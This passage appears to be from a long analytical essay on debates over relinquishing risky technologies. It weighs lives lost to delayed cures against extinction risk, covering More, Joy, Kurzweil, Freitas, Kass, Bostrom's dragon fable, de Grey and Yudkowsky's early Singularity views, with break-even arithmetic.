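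More turned to the people who would lose if technology were restrained. Implants were already restoring hearing and sight, he wrote, and billions of people would "continue to die of numerous diseases" that genetic and nanotechnological treatments could defeat. Like Joy, he worried about human extinction, but he saw it happening every day, one person at a time, and called ageing and death a "serial extinction". He argued that people protest when many die at once but hardly notice deaths that come singly, and that because ageing has always seemed inevitable, they persuade themselves it is natural or even desirable. He predicted that later generations would wonder why crowds had protested against genetically modified crops but never demanded faster research on ageing.

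Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Disease and ageing will go on killing billions of people unless somebody finds remedies.
2. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and related technologies could supply many of the remedies.
3. Relinquishment would prevent those remedies or delay them.
4. A death from disease or old age is as bad as a death in a sudden catastrophe, even though people are used to it.
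5. Anyone who knowingly holds back a remedy is complicit in the deaths that follow.
6. Relinquishment would not make humanity safer, or at least not by enough to outweigh those deaths.
7. Therefore relinquishment is wrong.

Without the sixth premise, the argument shows only that relinquishment would do some harm. More supports that premise by claiming that relinquishment cannot work, but an unenforceable ban would cause few deaths from delay, which undermines the third premise. More could partly answer this by pointing out that law-abiding laboratories do most medical research, so a ban that only they obeyed would delay cures while doing little to stop terrorists. That is a good objection to such a ban, but it does not apply to the universal agreement Joy was hoping for.

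More gave no count of deaths and no estimate of the chance of extinction. The closest he came to giving a probability was saying that global relinquishment had "practically zero" chance of success. His contrast also differs from the one in the drug debate. The FDA's critics compared people harmed by a bad drug with people who died waiting for a good one, while More compared people who die together with people who die separately. Someone who dies of old age is not an invisible victim in the drug critics' sense, because the family knows who has died. But nobody can observe whether a forgone technology would have saved that person, and More said little about that.

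The phrase "serial extinction" also blurs the difference between individual deaths and extinction. When people die one at a time, others are born and carry on what the dead had started, but after an extinction nobody is left. The phrase is partly justified on the person-affecting view, because each person who dies loses everything either way. On the impersonal view, however, it leaves out the main reason to fear extinction, which is the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

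### If relinquishment would work

If relinquishment succeeded and removed a 30 percent chance that everybody dies, it would save an expected 0.30 × 6 billion = 1.8 billion lives in a world of six billion people. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas later put natural deaths at about 52 million a year. If the new technologies could have prevented all of these deaths, the lives lost through relinquishment would equal the lives saved after 1.8 billion ÷ 52 million, or about 35 years. A shorter relinquishment would save more lives than were lost.

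The general formula is

t = (r × P) ÷ (N × f × p)

Here t is the break-even delay in years, r is the cut in the chance of extinction and P is the number of people alive. N, f and p mean the same as in the formula for deaths from delay. Multiplying f by p gives the share of deaths that people could expect the technology to prevent, and the break-even delay is very sensitive to this:

| Cut in the chance of extinction | All natural deaths prevented | Half prevented | A tenth prevented |
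|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 35 years | 69 years | 346 years |
| 3.5 percentage points | 4 years | 8 years | 40 years |
| 1 percentage point | 1 year | 2 years | 12 years |

The left-hand column is the most favourable to More, and the record of ordinary medicine does not support it. Three months before More's essay, Hanson (2000) told the Extropian list in *Value of Medicine* that medicine had added perhaps two years to life expectancy over the previous century or two. He had just read a 1994 paper in which the gains from particular treatments in the United States added up to about five years. Both figures are small compared with the roughly thirty years that Americans gained during the twentieth century. More could answer, perhaps rightly, that a cure for ageing would be unlike any earlier medicine, but past medical progress would then be poor evidence that such a cure was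 coming.

The top row is too favourable to Joy. It treats the 30 percent risk as a single danger that a few decades of restraint would remove, whereas John Leslie's estimate covered five centuries and included dangers that relinquishment would not reduce. Spread evenly over five centuries, the risk is about 0.07 percent a year, or 4.3 million expected deaths a year among six billion people. Each year of relinquishment would then save at most 4.3 million lives, but might allow up to 52 million deaths that the technologies would have prevented. From the first year, more people would die than be saved unless the technologies would have prevented less than about 8 percent of natural deaths.

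The calculation is also valid only if the danger has gone when relinquishment ends. If the technologies are still as dangerous when work resumes, the delay has only postponed the risk. To justify the deaths it causes, a temporary relinquishment has to give people time to make the technologies safer. A permanent one doesn't have to do this, but the deaths from it continue after the 35 years. More did not consider a temporary pause.

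Counting years of life changes the answer again. Extinction kills children as well as the old. If its average victim loses 40 years and a new treatment gives the average patient 10, the break-even delay rises from 35 years to about 138. But if the technologies ended ageing, a person rescued from old age might gain centuries, while relinquishment would give the people it saved only an ordinary lifespan, so the break-even delay would be much shorter than 35 years. Counting future people would lengthen the delay. If extinction prevented ten future lives for every present life it ended, the break-even delay in the top left-hand cell would rise to about 380 years.

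If relinquishment would work, the forgone cures are a serious loss but do not settle the question. More wrote that he could not reconcile relinquishment with "any plausible ethical perspective", which is too strong. Someone who cared only about people alive in 2000, and who thought the 30 percent risk applied to the next few decades, could favour twenty years of effective relinquishment because it would save lives.

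More might have rejected the whole calculation, though. Near the end of the essay he wrote that, like Nietzsche, he found mere survival inadequate. He argued that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress.

This remark fits badly with the rest of his case. He had just condemned relinquishment because people would die, and if deaths matter that much, a 30 percent chance of killing everyone must matter too. A reader who agrees that progress can outweigh survival has less reason to be moved by the deaths of patients. More also didn't say how large an improvement in the odds of survival he would turn down. Turning down a one-in-a-million improvement for the sake of knowledge is very different from turning down one of 30 percentage points,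 especially when billions of other people share the risk and many of them would choose safety.

A more sympathetic reading is that More meant a species loses much of what makes survival worthwhile if it survives by permanently giving up knowledge and growth. Bostrom's definition of existential risk similarly includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. On this reading, the remark is a reasonable objection to relinquishing a whole field forever, but a weak one to delaying it.

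### Kurzweil's narrower relinquishment

Ray Kurzweil, whose 1998 conversation with Joy had started him worrying, agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against sceptics. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asked whether anyone should tell "the millions of people afflicted with cancer" that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the technology. He made the forgone cures vivid by pointing to living patients, as the AIDS activists had done at the FDA. He also exaggerated the proposal, since Joy had not asked for an end to all bioengineered treatments and had even spoken well of golden rice.

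To justify treating the proposal so broadly, Kurzweil quoted a passage saying that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, because medical progress depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment. He then revealed that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Kurzweil thought Kaczynski was right that the benefits and risks are entangled but wrong about which are greater. If they are entangled, giving up a field such as nanotechnology would mean losing far more than the cures that come directly from it. Kurzweil added that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

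Kurzweil nevertheless supported relinquishment at what he called a "fine-grained" level. He mentioned a guideline, proposed by the Foresight Institute, that nanotechnologists not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment, and a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. In the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a machine would have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server, so the server's operators could stop the machine from multiplying by withholding them.

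Fine-grained relinquishment is compatible with the point about entanglement if whole fields are entangled and particular designs are not. Medical nanomachines do not need to carry their own copying instructions, so banning designs that do would delay few cures, if any. This keeps N × f × p close to zero in the break-even formula, so the ban can last indefinitely even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Fine-grained relinquishment is a better answer to Joy than the appeal to cancer patients.

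More had already pointed out that careless or malicious developers would ignore limits like the broadcast architecture, so Kurzweil also wanted regulators and computer-assisted surveillance. Kurzweil conceded, too, that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, because organisms carry their own genetic code. He hoped that nanotechnology might eventually supply the code from outside, but until then the safeguard would not protect against an engineered plague.

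Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated their damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He acknowledged that these viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator. Perhaps they would, but computer defences improved largely because engineers studied the attacks that got through, and nobody would be left to study an attack that caused extinction.

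### Reynolds, Kopel and the biological weapons treaty

In one sentence of *Wait a Nano-Second…* (2000), the law professor Glenn Reynolds and Dave Kopel of the Independence Institute, a think tank, listed cheap space travel, cancer cures and bodies that stay young for longer among the benefits that society would lose by relinquishing nanotechnology. They thought it "even worse" that relinquishment would probably speed up destructive nanotechnology. Two days after the article appeared, Atkins (2000) forwarded it to the Extropian list in *Dangers of Bill Joy's nanotech-thinking, from National Review*.

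The evidence came from Ed Regis's history of germ warfare, *The Biology of Doom*, and concerned the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Joy had taken as a model. Before the treaty, the American and Soviet programmes had been roughly equal, and neither government gave them much priority. Afterwards, the Soviet Union expected the Americans to obey the ban, so it could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. It set up an organization called Biopreparat, expanded its stocks of anthrax and turned smallpox into a weapon.

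The example shows that an agreement can increase the incentive to break it, which is a real problem for Joy. But Reynolds and Kopel also reported that nobody had used those weapons, and that Regis attributed this to political and cultural restraints. Joy hoped to strengthen such restraints with his oath for scientists. The treaty also has little bearing on forgone cures, because it prohibits weapons, not medical research.

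Reynolds, a Foresight Institute board member, went further in a separate reply quoted in the institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*. He suggested that dangerous uses might have the advantage while nanotechnology was young and that people could probably contain them once it matured. Limits on research might therefore lengthen the "window of vulnerability". His argument, which depends entirely on defence overtaking attack, implies that there is no trade-off between cures and safety because faster research would bring both sooner.

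### Joy's answer

Joy did not expect defence to overtake attack. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he said that a defence against engineered viruses would have to be perfect, like an immune system that can deal with every disease, including unknown ones, and he thought this impossible. He worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture causing a disaster nobody had foreseen. More's warning about disarming the responsible does not address this fear, because the responsible people would themselves cause the accident.

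Joy was more open to extending life than his critics suggested. He thought people might still lengthen their lives substantially "in our bodies as we know them" if they proceeded with extreme caution. He said it might be possible to eliminate the danger and recklessness if everyone could agree that there was no need to rush.

In a later interview, *How much do we need to know?*, Joy considered what would happen if researchers turned AIDS into a chronic disease, or found broad-spectrum cures for many diseases, and in doing so made their tools available to everyone, including people of bad intent. He did not know how anyone would defend against what such people could do. Like Kurzweil, he thought that the good and bad uses were entangled, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that the cures themselves could spread the means of making a plague. Since he was worried about universal access to the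 tools, one response would be to develop the cures while restricting who can use the methods. That would delay far fewer treatments than giving up the research.

Joy's weakest claim is that nobody needs to rush. Humanity as a whole can reach the same cures in 2060 instead of 2030, but nearly everyone who would die in between needs them sooner. This is the strongest part of More's essay, and Joy had no reply except that unrestrained technology might kill all of those people even earlier.

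### How much came from the drug debate

More had used the drug-lag argument against the FDA five years before Joy wrote, in an article about life extension, the Extropians' main cause. In *Live Freely, Live Longer*, published in the libertarian magazine *The Freeman*, More (1995) wrote that the delay in introducing beta blockers "may have resulted in 10,000 unnecessary deaths annually", the same annual figure as Wardell's. He also described the uneven blame that makes regulators over-cautious, and cited Peltzman and Milton Friedman.

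The argument was also circulating on the Extropian list. In *ABOLISH THE FDA?*, posted in October, Goddard (1999) suggested that delaying life-saving treatments might do more harm than letting bad drugs onto the market, and found it convincing that tens of thousands had died because the FDA kept out propranolol. In *FDA (ZOG) vs. COG*, posted in June, Delaney (2000) reposted an earlier message that mocked libertarians for repeating that the FDA "has murdered" people. He thought the agency was a mess, but that the dietary supplements its enemies were defending did little or nothing for longevity. He argued that people who wanted longer lives should fund basic science and fight the bans on stem cell research. His point about research also helps to separate More's case from that of the FDA's critics. A slow regulator delays an existing treatment, whereas relinquishment would stop the research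 that might lead to one, so the possible loss is larger and much less certain.

The reply to Joy does not mention the FDA, drug lag, Peltzman or beta blockers. More may well have had them in mind, but the text does not show it, and his contrast between sudden and gradual death came from somewhere else. The evidence of borrowing is in what he wrote before and after the reply. *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) asks anyone proposing a restriction to account for "opportunities foregone" and to estimate what would be lost by abandoning the technology. It gives no method for doing so. An Econlib (2007) post praised More for seeing that progress nobody sees, because it was never allowed, is as much a loss as the visible ones.

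More brought the two debates together in a draft book chapter that he posted online in August 2010, ending with *Perils, Part 6* (2010). There he described wrongful approval and wrongful delay, quoted Commissioner Schmidt on the hearings that never happened, and in the next paragraph turned to Joy as another example of excessive precaution. He also drew on Sam Kazman, who had complained in *Better Never?* (2003) that arguments over the risks of new medicines often overshadow the risks of the diseases. Kazman had countered "better safe than sorry" with two other proverbs, "he who hesitates is lost" and "make hay while the sun shines". More used the same three proverbs to make the same point.

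By then More was also counting deaths he attributed to the withdrawal of a vaccine. Wyeth withdrew its rotavirus vaccine in 1999, nine months after launch, because of a possible link to a bowel obstruction, and no other rotavirus vaccine was available for five years. More cited an estimate of one extra obstruction for every 32,000 vaccinated infants. In the developing world, rotavirus killed one child in 250, or 128 in 32,000. It killed 600,000 children a year worldwide, and More concluded that withdrawing the vaccine had killed "millions". Five years of deaths at that rate total 3 million, but the vaccine would have prevented them all only if it had reached every child and never failed. If it had reached half the children and worked in half of those, it would have prevented 750,000 deaths. At the rate More cited, vaccinating half the world's newborns for those five years would have caused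 about 10,000 extra obstructions, many of them treatable.

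## Robert Freitas's count of natural deaths

Max More's reply to Joy did not include a number of deaths. Robert Freitas, the author of the 1999 book *Nanomedicine*, gave one in a November 2002 lecture in Newport Beach, California. Alcor, an organization that freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, hosted the lecture. Freitas wanted the audience to see ordinary death as a catastrophe, and much of the lecture is arithmetic.

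### Deaths, books and dollars

Robert Freitas's *Death is an Outrage* (KurzweilAI, 2003) starts from a worldwide total of nearly 55 million deaths in 2001. Freitas excluded accidents, suicides and war and called the other 52 million deaths "natural", or about 142,000 a day. For comparison, he put the plague at 15 million deaths a year, the Second World War at 9 million a year, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 at fewer than 22 million in all. He concluded that natural death was the greatest catastrophe humanity had ever faced.

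But plague and influenza are natural causes by his own definition, so he was partly comparing a whole with its parts. He also ignored population size. In a world of six billion people, 52 million deaths is less than 1 percent. In the fourteenth century, with perhaps 400 million people alive, 15 million plague deaths a year was nearly 4 percent, on top of the usual deaths.

Freitas then estimated how much knowledge is lost through these deaths. If each person's life held enough to fill just one book, the loss would be 52 million books a year, almost three times the 18 million in the Library of Congress.

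To estimate the cost in money, Freitas used economists' estimates of what people will pay to avoid risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5 million to save one expected life. About a dozen studies had put the value of a life between $3 million and $7 million. The value falls with age because fewer years remain, so Freitas averaged the values for each age, weighted by the number of Americans who died at that age in 2000. A slide by Freitas (2002) gives the average as $2,051,955. Multiplying this by 52 million deaths gives about $107 trillion, which he rounded to $100 trillion a year. He estimated the world's entire net worth at $91 trillion and its annual output at $33 trillion.

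One reader on the Extropian list found the death figures tiring. Robert Bradbury, who had worked in the field, replied that he had never seen anyone discuss the economic figures.

Freitas thought it conservative to assume that people everywhere die at the same ages as Americans, and it was, since people in poor countries die younger. But he also valued every life at the American figure. World output was about $5,500 per person, compared with about $36,000 in the United States. If the value of a life is proportional to income, his total drops to about $16 trillion. It is reasonable to refuse to value a poor person's life less, but then comparing the total with the world's wealth means little, because these values are supposed to reflect what people could pay.

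The $100 trillion also covers only the years that the dead could have expected to live under existing medicine. Freitas thought nanomedicine could give people far more years, and he calculated how many by holding the risk of death constant over time, as if a treatment kept each person's body at a fixed age.

| Age at which the body stays | Freitas's expected age at death | Yearly hazard this implies | Average age at death at that hazard |
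|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 0.12 percent | about 860 |
| 40 | 300 | 0.27 percent | about 415 |
| 50 | 178 | 0.54 percent | about 235 |
| 60 | 113 | 1.3 percent | about 135 |

The last two columns are calculated from Freitas's results, which fit the median age at death rather than the average. The median is the age by which half the group would have died. With a constant hazard, it is 0.69 ÷ hazard years ahead, while the average is 1 ÷ hazard years ahead. For boys aged 1 to 4 in 1850, for example, Freitas gave a hazard of 2.4 percent and an expected age at death of 31. The median formula gives 29 more years, which is about what he reported, while the average would be 42 more years. So Freitas, if anything, understated lifespans.

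Freitas estimated that a person whose body stayed in its late teens would live about 900 years, or about 1,100 if they also escaped 99 percent of medically preventable conditions. Accidents and suicides would then limit lifespan. In 2026, Bostrom assumed a similar constant risk of death and calculated a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

### From natural deaths to deaths from delay

Freitas ended with "let's get on with it", but he did not accuse anyone of holding nanomedicine back, and he mentioned no ban, regulator or opponent. His figure of 52 million counts everyone who died of natural causes, not deaths from delay, though others treated it as the latter. In Fight Aging!'s *The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant*, a notice recommending a story by Bostrom, every year of delay brings "another fifty million deaths that might have been prevented".

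That is roughly the largest number the formula for deaths from delay can give for one year, because it assumes that the technology is certain to work and would prevent every natural death. Many of the 52 million died of things that medicine could already prevent, including the 600,000 children a year in More's figure for rotavirus. In *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine* (2013), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey attributes only about 100,000 of the world's 150,000 or so daily deaths to ageing, or 36.5 million a year. That leaves some 15 million of the 52 million natural deaths from other causes. Many of these people lacked vaccines, clean water or a clinic, and an expensive new machine would probably have reached them late as well.

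If nanorobots had a 10 percent chance of preventing half of the 36.5 million annual deaths from ageing, a year's delay would cause 1.8 million expected deaths. That is far more than anyone has attributed to a delayed heart drug, but only 3.5 percent of the 52 million natural deaths Freitas counted.

Patients would gain centuries of life only if the technology stopped ageing itself. The President's Council on Bioethics wrote in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that eliminating diabetes, all cardiovascular disease and all cancer would raise American life expectancy only from 78 to about 90.

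### What happened to the forecast

Freitas expected the first medical nanorobots in perhaps 10 to 20 years, between 2012 and 2022. He imagined devices entering each of the body's four trillion tissue cells to clear out waste, replace damaged chromosomes and repair structures the cell could not. He acknowledged that the work was "still mostly theoretical" and that many of the machines had no complete design. He later explained in *From Science Fiction to Medical Reality*, in Harvey Mudd College Magazine, that he had spent a decade on manufacturing methods because building nanorobots would require nanofactories.

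In 2026 Freitas, Ralph Merkle and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies reported the first experimental results. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes how the researchers removed chosen hydrogen and silicon atoms, placed carbon fragments at chosen sites and formed bonds between carbon atoms by repeated mechanical operations. They have answered critics who doubted that anyone could control chemical reactions this way. But a nanorobot would have to work in a warm, wet cell. According to Future Timeline (2026), the researchers worked at –269°C, and medical uses remain distant.

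No nanorobot of the kind Freitas described has treated anyone. Stacker's *Tiny surgical robots are bringing AI inside the human body* describes two of the devices closest to use in patients. One can pull biopsy tools or catheters behind it, and its first human procedures are planned for 2026. The other is a steerable capsule just under a millimetre across. Both are much too large to enter a cell.

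Suppose the world had followed Joy in 2000 and given up nanotechnology permanently. If Freitas's forecast had been right and the first machines had prevented every natural death at once, the ban would have killed between 208 million and 728 million people by 2026, depending on whether they arrived in 2022 or 2012. The actual toll from the missing nanorobots is zero so far, because nobody has them even without a ban. (A very broad ban might also have stopped the fat particles that carry the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which would have cost many lives, but Joy was worried about machines that copy themselves.)

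The missed date matters less for a temporary delay, because a one-year delay means that a year's worth of patients die whether the cure was due in 2022 or 2072. De Grey made this point in his 2007 essay *Old People Are People Too* by noting that courts punish a killer who sets a booby trap as severely as one who uses a gun, although the trap's victim dies much later. But a longer wait gives other treatments more time to arrive first, and the missed date is also a reason to trust Freitas's judgement less on whether nanorobots will work at all.

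Freitas's second forecast was no more accurate. American life expectancy at birth was rising by 2.3 years per decade, and he thought new resources and technology could raise this to 10 years per decade within 10 to 20 years, so that life expectancy would rise as fast as people aged. It rose from about 77 years in 2002 to 78.4 in 2023, a gain of less than one year per decade. Life expectancy at birth was also the wrong measure, because it had risen mainly through preventing deaths in childhood. By Freitas's own figures, the age a 70-year-old could expect to reach had risen only from 80 to 83 since 1850.

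### Kass's defence of mortality

All these estimates assume that a death in old age is a loss society should prevent. Leon Kass, a physician and professor at the University of Chicago, had disputed this before Freitas spoke. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things in May 2001, he argued that mortality is a blessing, even for the individual.

Kass defended the fact that a full human life has a limit, but he saw no virtue in any particular person's death, including that of a child or young adult. He wished that no more of his own loved ones would die.

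Kass thought more years would not bring proportionately more pleasure, and asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 percent more games. He also argued that a limit makes people serious, because knowing that time is short gives them a reason to do something worthwhile with it. Homer's immortal gods, by contrast, live frivolous lives as spectators of human beings. Love and the sense of beauty may depend on knowing that their objects will not last. People who cannot die also cannot give their lives for anything, whether by dying in battle or by spending their few years on something noble. Kass made exceptions for the desire to understand, which needs no deadline, and for the best friendships, which might keep growing.

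His deeper claim was that longer life would not satisfy the longing behind the wish for it. People want wisdom, wholeness or God, he argued, and more years of the same life will not supply them. He also argued that the pursuit of endless youth is hostile to children, who exist to take their parents' place. In his view, most people eventually stop seeing the world afresh even if their bodies stay healthy, so hope and boldness have to come from the young.

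Kass also argued against seeking even a little more time, because nobody can say how many extra years would be reasonable, so ten would lead to twenty and then to more. He thought that even staying vigorous until a sudden death at the usual age would have a drawback, because decline prepares people to die, and without it every death would come as a shock.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass chaired, was more cautious two years later. It called the moral case for longer life strong, perhaps strong enough to overwhelm every objection, and accepted that the advantages might outweigh the dangers for an individual considered alone. It worried more about what would happen if everyone took the treatment. Each generation would stay in its prime for decades, and the young would find "a glut of the able" above them. Institutions would wait much longer for leaders with new ideas, and society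 might devote less energy to bringing up the young. Slower ageing could become a tragedy of the commons, in which something each person reasonably wants leaves everyone worse off once they all have it. The fact that nearly everyone wants to live longer does not answer this objection.

The council supported helping everyone reach the natural lifespan but had doubts about lengthening it. Its members also considered whether, if long lives are harmful, people should give back some of the thirty years that American life expectancy had gained since 1900. They rejected this and wanted more people to enjoy the gain. Their doubts therefore apply to only part of Freitas's total, since they would still count a child's death from malaria or a parent's death from cancer at fifty as a loss.

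Kass's psychological claims are the weakest part of his case. He supported them with poets and examples instead of data, and the council admitted that nobody had studied the effects of the thirty years added to life in the twentieth century. The lives Freitas described would also end, and with a 0.12 percent risk of death each year, any year might be a person's last. People could still risk their lives for others, and the sacrifice would be greater because they would have more to lose. Kass's argument about urgency is stronger, since a death that will probably come in several centuries gives people little reason to act soon.

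His argument about children is stronger than it first appears. If the Earth can support only a fixed number of people, lives of 900 years leave room for a twelfth as many births as lives of 75 years, and the total number of years lived stays the same. On the impersonal view, the benefit of ending ageing would then have to come from less illness and grief, or from preserving the knowledge whose loss Freitas compared to burning books. On the person-affecting view, people who are never born lose nothing, and the deaths count in full. De Grey rejects the premise of a fixed population because he expects cleaner technology to let the planet support more people.

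### The dragon and the last train

Bostrom answered Kass with *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, a story that appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005. In it, a dragon demands a daily tribute of people to eat, 10,000 at first and eventually 100,000. The victims are always elderly. Nobody can kill the dragon, so the king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time, and learned men explain that being eaten is part of what it means to be human.

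In Bostrom's fable, the king holds a public hearing when engineers propose a missile to kill the dragon. His adviser on morality says the finitude of life is a blessing "for every individual, whether he knows it or not", which is Kass's phrase with one word left out. A small boy then shouts that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back, and the crowd sides with him. The dragon represents ageing, and Bostrom argues that the reasons for getting rid of ageing are just as compelling. He calculated that if a cure took 25 years instead of 24, more people than lived in Canada would die in the extra year. That is about 70 deaths a minute, or 100,000 a day, which matches de Grey's count.

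In the fable, before the project to kill the dragon began, the king had lost one petition during a war against a tiger and put off another to deal with rattlesnakes. When the dragon falls, he asks why they started so late, since they could have killed it five or ten years earlier. At 100,000 deaths a day, a five-year delay meant about 180 million deaths and gained nothing.

The other delay comes at the end, when the missile is ready a week early. Launching it at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back four years, so the king orders the engineers to check everything again. Four more years of tribute would kill 146 million people. The extra week therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of failure by at least half a percentage point (700,000 ÷ 146 million). Later the boy from the hearing, now a young man, begs the king to stop the last train, which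 is carrying his father and about a thousand others. The king refuses because a missed delivery might make the dragon move. By the same calculation, he is right if stopping the train would raise the chance of failure by more than about 1 in 146,000.

Afterwards the king kneels and asks the young man to forgive him. The young man replies that it was not the king's fault and thanks him for saving the rest of the family. So Bostrom's story condemns delay caused by indifference but accepts delay that makes success more likely, even when the victims are known by name.

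As a reply to Kass, the fable assumes too much. The dragon is a separate animal, and its elderly victims are as healthy as the young, so killing it need not change anything else about human life. Kass and the council thought that ageing shapes a whole life, including youth. Bostrom acknowledged that longer lives might bring overpopulation and a loss of purpose, but left these problems for later. The boy's complaint does reveal a gap in Kass's position, because Kass saw no virtue in any particular death, and Freitas's total is made up of particular deaths.

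### De Grey and his critics

In Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, de Grey uses the daily count to measure his own work, saying that every day he brings forward the defeat of ageing will save 100,000 lives. This assumes that ageing will certainly be defeated. In 2013 he gave the first therapies about a fifty-fifty chance of being developed within 25 years, and expected them to add about thirty years of healthy life. He hoped that researchers would use those thirty years to find better treatments, and so on indefinitely. De Grey has also defined the 100,000 differently at different times. In the interview they are people who die of causes that rarely kill young adults, but in the 2013 talk he counts "anything that kills older people", which would include a car accident.

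De Grey's 2007 essay opened a debate in *Cato Unbound*, the online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. He thought that people had talked themselves into accepting ageing because they could not escape it. He called this the "pro-aging trance" and argued that "our inaction today costs lives".

The bioethicist Daniel Callahan, then 77, replied that everyone thought it a tragedy when one of his children died a few months after birth, but nobody did when his mother died at 86, because she had had a good and full life. He added that longer life expectancy only postpones death and does not save lives.

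De Grey answered that, by the same reasoning, a treatment for Callahan's child would not have saved a life either, since the child would still have died eventually. He also pointed out that before 1800 at least 40 percent of babies died before their first birthday, and society accepted this. People began to find those deaths intolerable once they could prevent them, and he expected the same to happen with ageing.

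This is a good explanation of why people accept deaths they cannot prevent. It does not show that all deaths are equally bad, and de Grey went too far when he claimed that a death at 2,000 would be just as tragic as one at 2. Everybody dies once, so if every death were equally tragic whenever it came, postponing one would gain nothing. De Grey's case must depend on the extra years, and by that measure Callahan's child lost far more than Callahan's mother did, unless medicine could have given her centuries.

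Callahan mainly demanded a rough plan of how work, promotion, childbearing and retirement would change. The science writer Ronald Bailey replied that nobody had solved the problems of farming or electricity in advance either, and that people who tired of living could stop the treatment. That option would not help a young person waiting for an older one to retire, but Bailey pointed to term limits for politicians and to Bill Gates, who founded Microsoft instead of waiting to take over IBM.

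Diana Schaub, a political scientist on the President's Council, thought that thousand-year lives would produce a dystopia in which tyrants might rule for centuries. But in *Eros and Thanatos*, published in Cato Unbound, she denied that she or anyone else had called for a ban on the research. She preferred to give money to fight malnutrition and childhood diseases, which people already had some hope of defeating.

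De Grey later answered this kind of objection by saying that even a 1 percent chance of success would justify the effort because ageing kills so many. But whether it does depends on how much sooner the money would bring a cure. His research foundation had a budget of about $4 million in 2012. If that brought a cure forward by one day, with a 1 percent chance that the cure would work, it would save an expected 1,000 lives at $4,000 each, roughly what the best malaria charities spend to save a child. If it brought the cure forward by an hour, each life would cost $96,000.

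## Yudkowsky in 2001 and Bostrom in 2003 on speed and safety

Freitas and de Grey wanted more research on the body. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wanted to build a machine that could do such research far better than people can. He called the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence the Singularity, a term he took from the novelist Vernor Vinge.

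In January 2001 a member of the Extropian list wrote that Yudkowsky did not care what became of humanity as long as it survived to produce a superintelligence. The member suspected that this attitude was part of what worried Bill Joy. Another member replied that Yudkowsky surely cared about people living now, and Yudkowsky agreed. In *more on Brand and the Singularity idea* (2001), posted on 16 January, he wrote that he had believed since he first heard the word "Singularity" that one of the Singularity's "primary moral drivers" was to stop the deaths of 150,000 people a day, and that it had no conflict of interest with humanity.

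Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year, the same total that Freitas later started from. By 2001, Yudkowsky had come to accept that making a superintelligence friendly might take additional effort, and he had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. At his daily rate, about 930 million people would die in the 17 years between those dates.

### Why AI looked like the shortest way to every cure

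Yudkowsky thought that a problem is hard only for minds of a certain level and would look obvious to a much better one. He therefore expected superintelligence to deal with every disease, whereas a new heart drug does nothing about cancer. On this view, f, the share of deaths the technology would prevent in the formula for deaths from delay, moves towards 100 percent. Separate work on gene therapy or nanorobots also looks like a detour, since a superintelligence could design those too.

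He expected progress to be fast as well. In March 2000 the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published a letter from him, which he reposted to the list in *What is the singularity?* (2001). He argued that if computing speeds double every two years and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling would take one year, then six months, then three, and the total would never exceed four years. Yudkowsky called this speculation half-serious, and it leaves out everything that does not speed up with thought. For example, a trial of a heart drug has to wait to see which patients have heart attacks, though a superintelligence might predict the result well enough to need fewer trials.

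In *life extension advocacy plans* (July 2001), Yudkowsky worried about whether his grandparents would live to see the Singularity, but told people under forty that they had essentially "a cast-iron guarantee" against dying of old age, though new technologies might kill them instead. He thought everything would be settled either way before 2030, and probably within ten years, though it might take until 2020 if something unexpected got in the way. The 2008 and 2020 dates have both passed without a Singularity.

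### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, traced this attitude to his upbringing. He recalled growing up distrusting anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he suspected them of wanting to regulate it out of existence. He defended this distrust by citing the FDA's record, and wrote of "the many silent deaths of regulation". He himself connected the drug debate to his early enthusiasm for AI, though he did not say that he had known about drug approval as a boy.

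The yearly figures in Yudkowsky's essay are ten times too high. He wrote that slow approval protects 5,000 people a year and harms at least 20,000 to 120,000, but Gieringer gave very close to the same numbers per decade. The ratio of harm to protection is unaffected. One reader objected that the comparison leaves out the worthless remedies people would try to sell if there were no regulator. Another thought it a mistake to generalize from medicine to all technology, since an unsafe steam engine might have killed dozens of people and later inventions could kill far more.

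In 1997 or 1998, during an argument about whether it would be easy to defend against nanotechnology, Yudkowsky realised that nanotechnology might cause human extinction. Until then he had thought that "only individual lives were at stake". He kept his plan but changed the reason for it, deciding that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology did. He thus treated the risk of extinction as a reason to hurry, though Joy gave it as a reason to stop. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005. He wrote that supporters should oppose any regulation of AI and evade it if it passed, and that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

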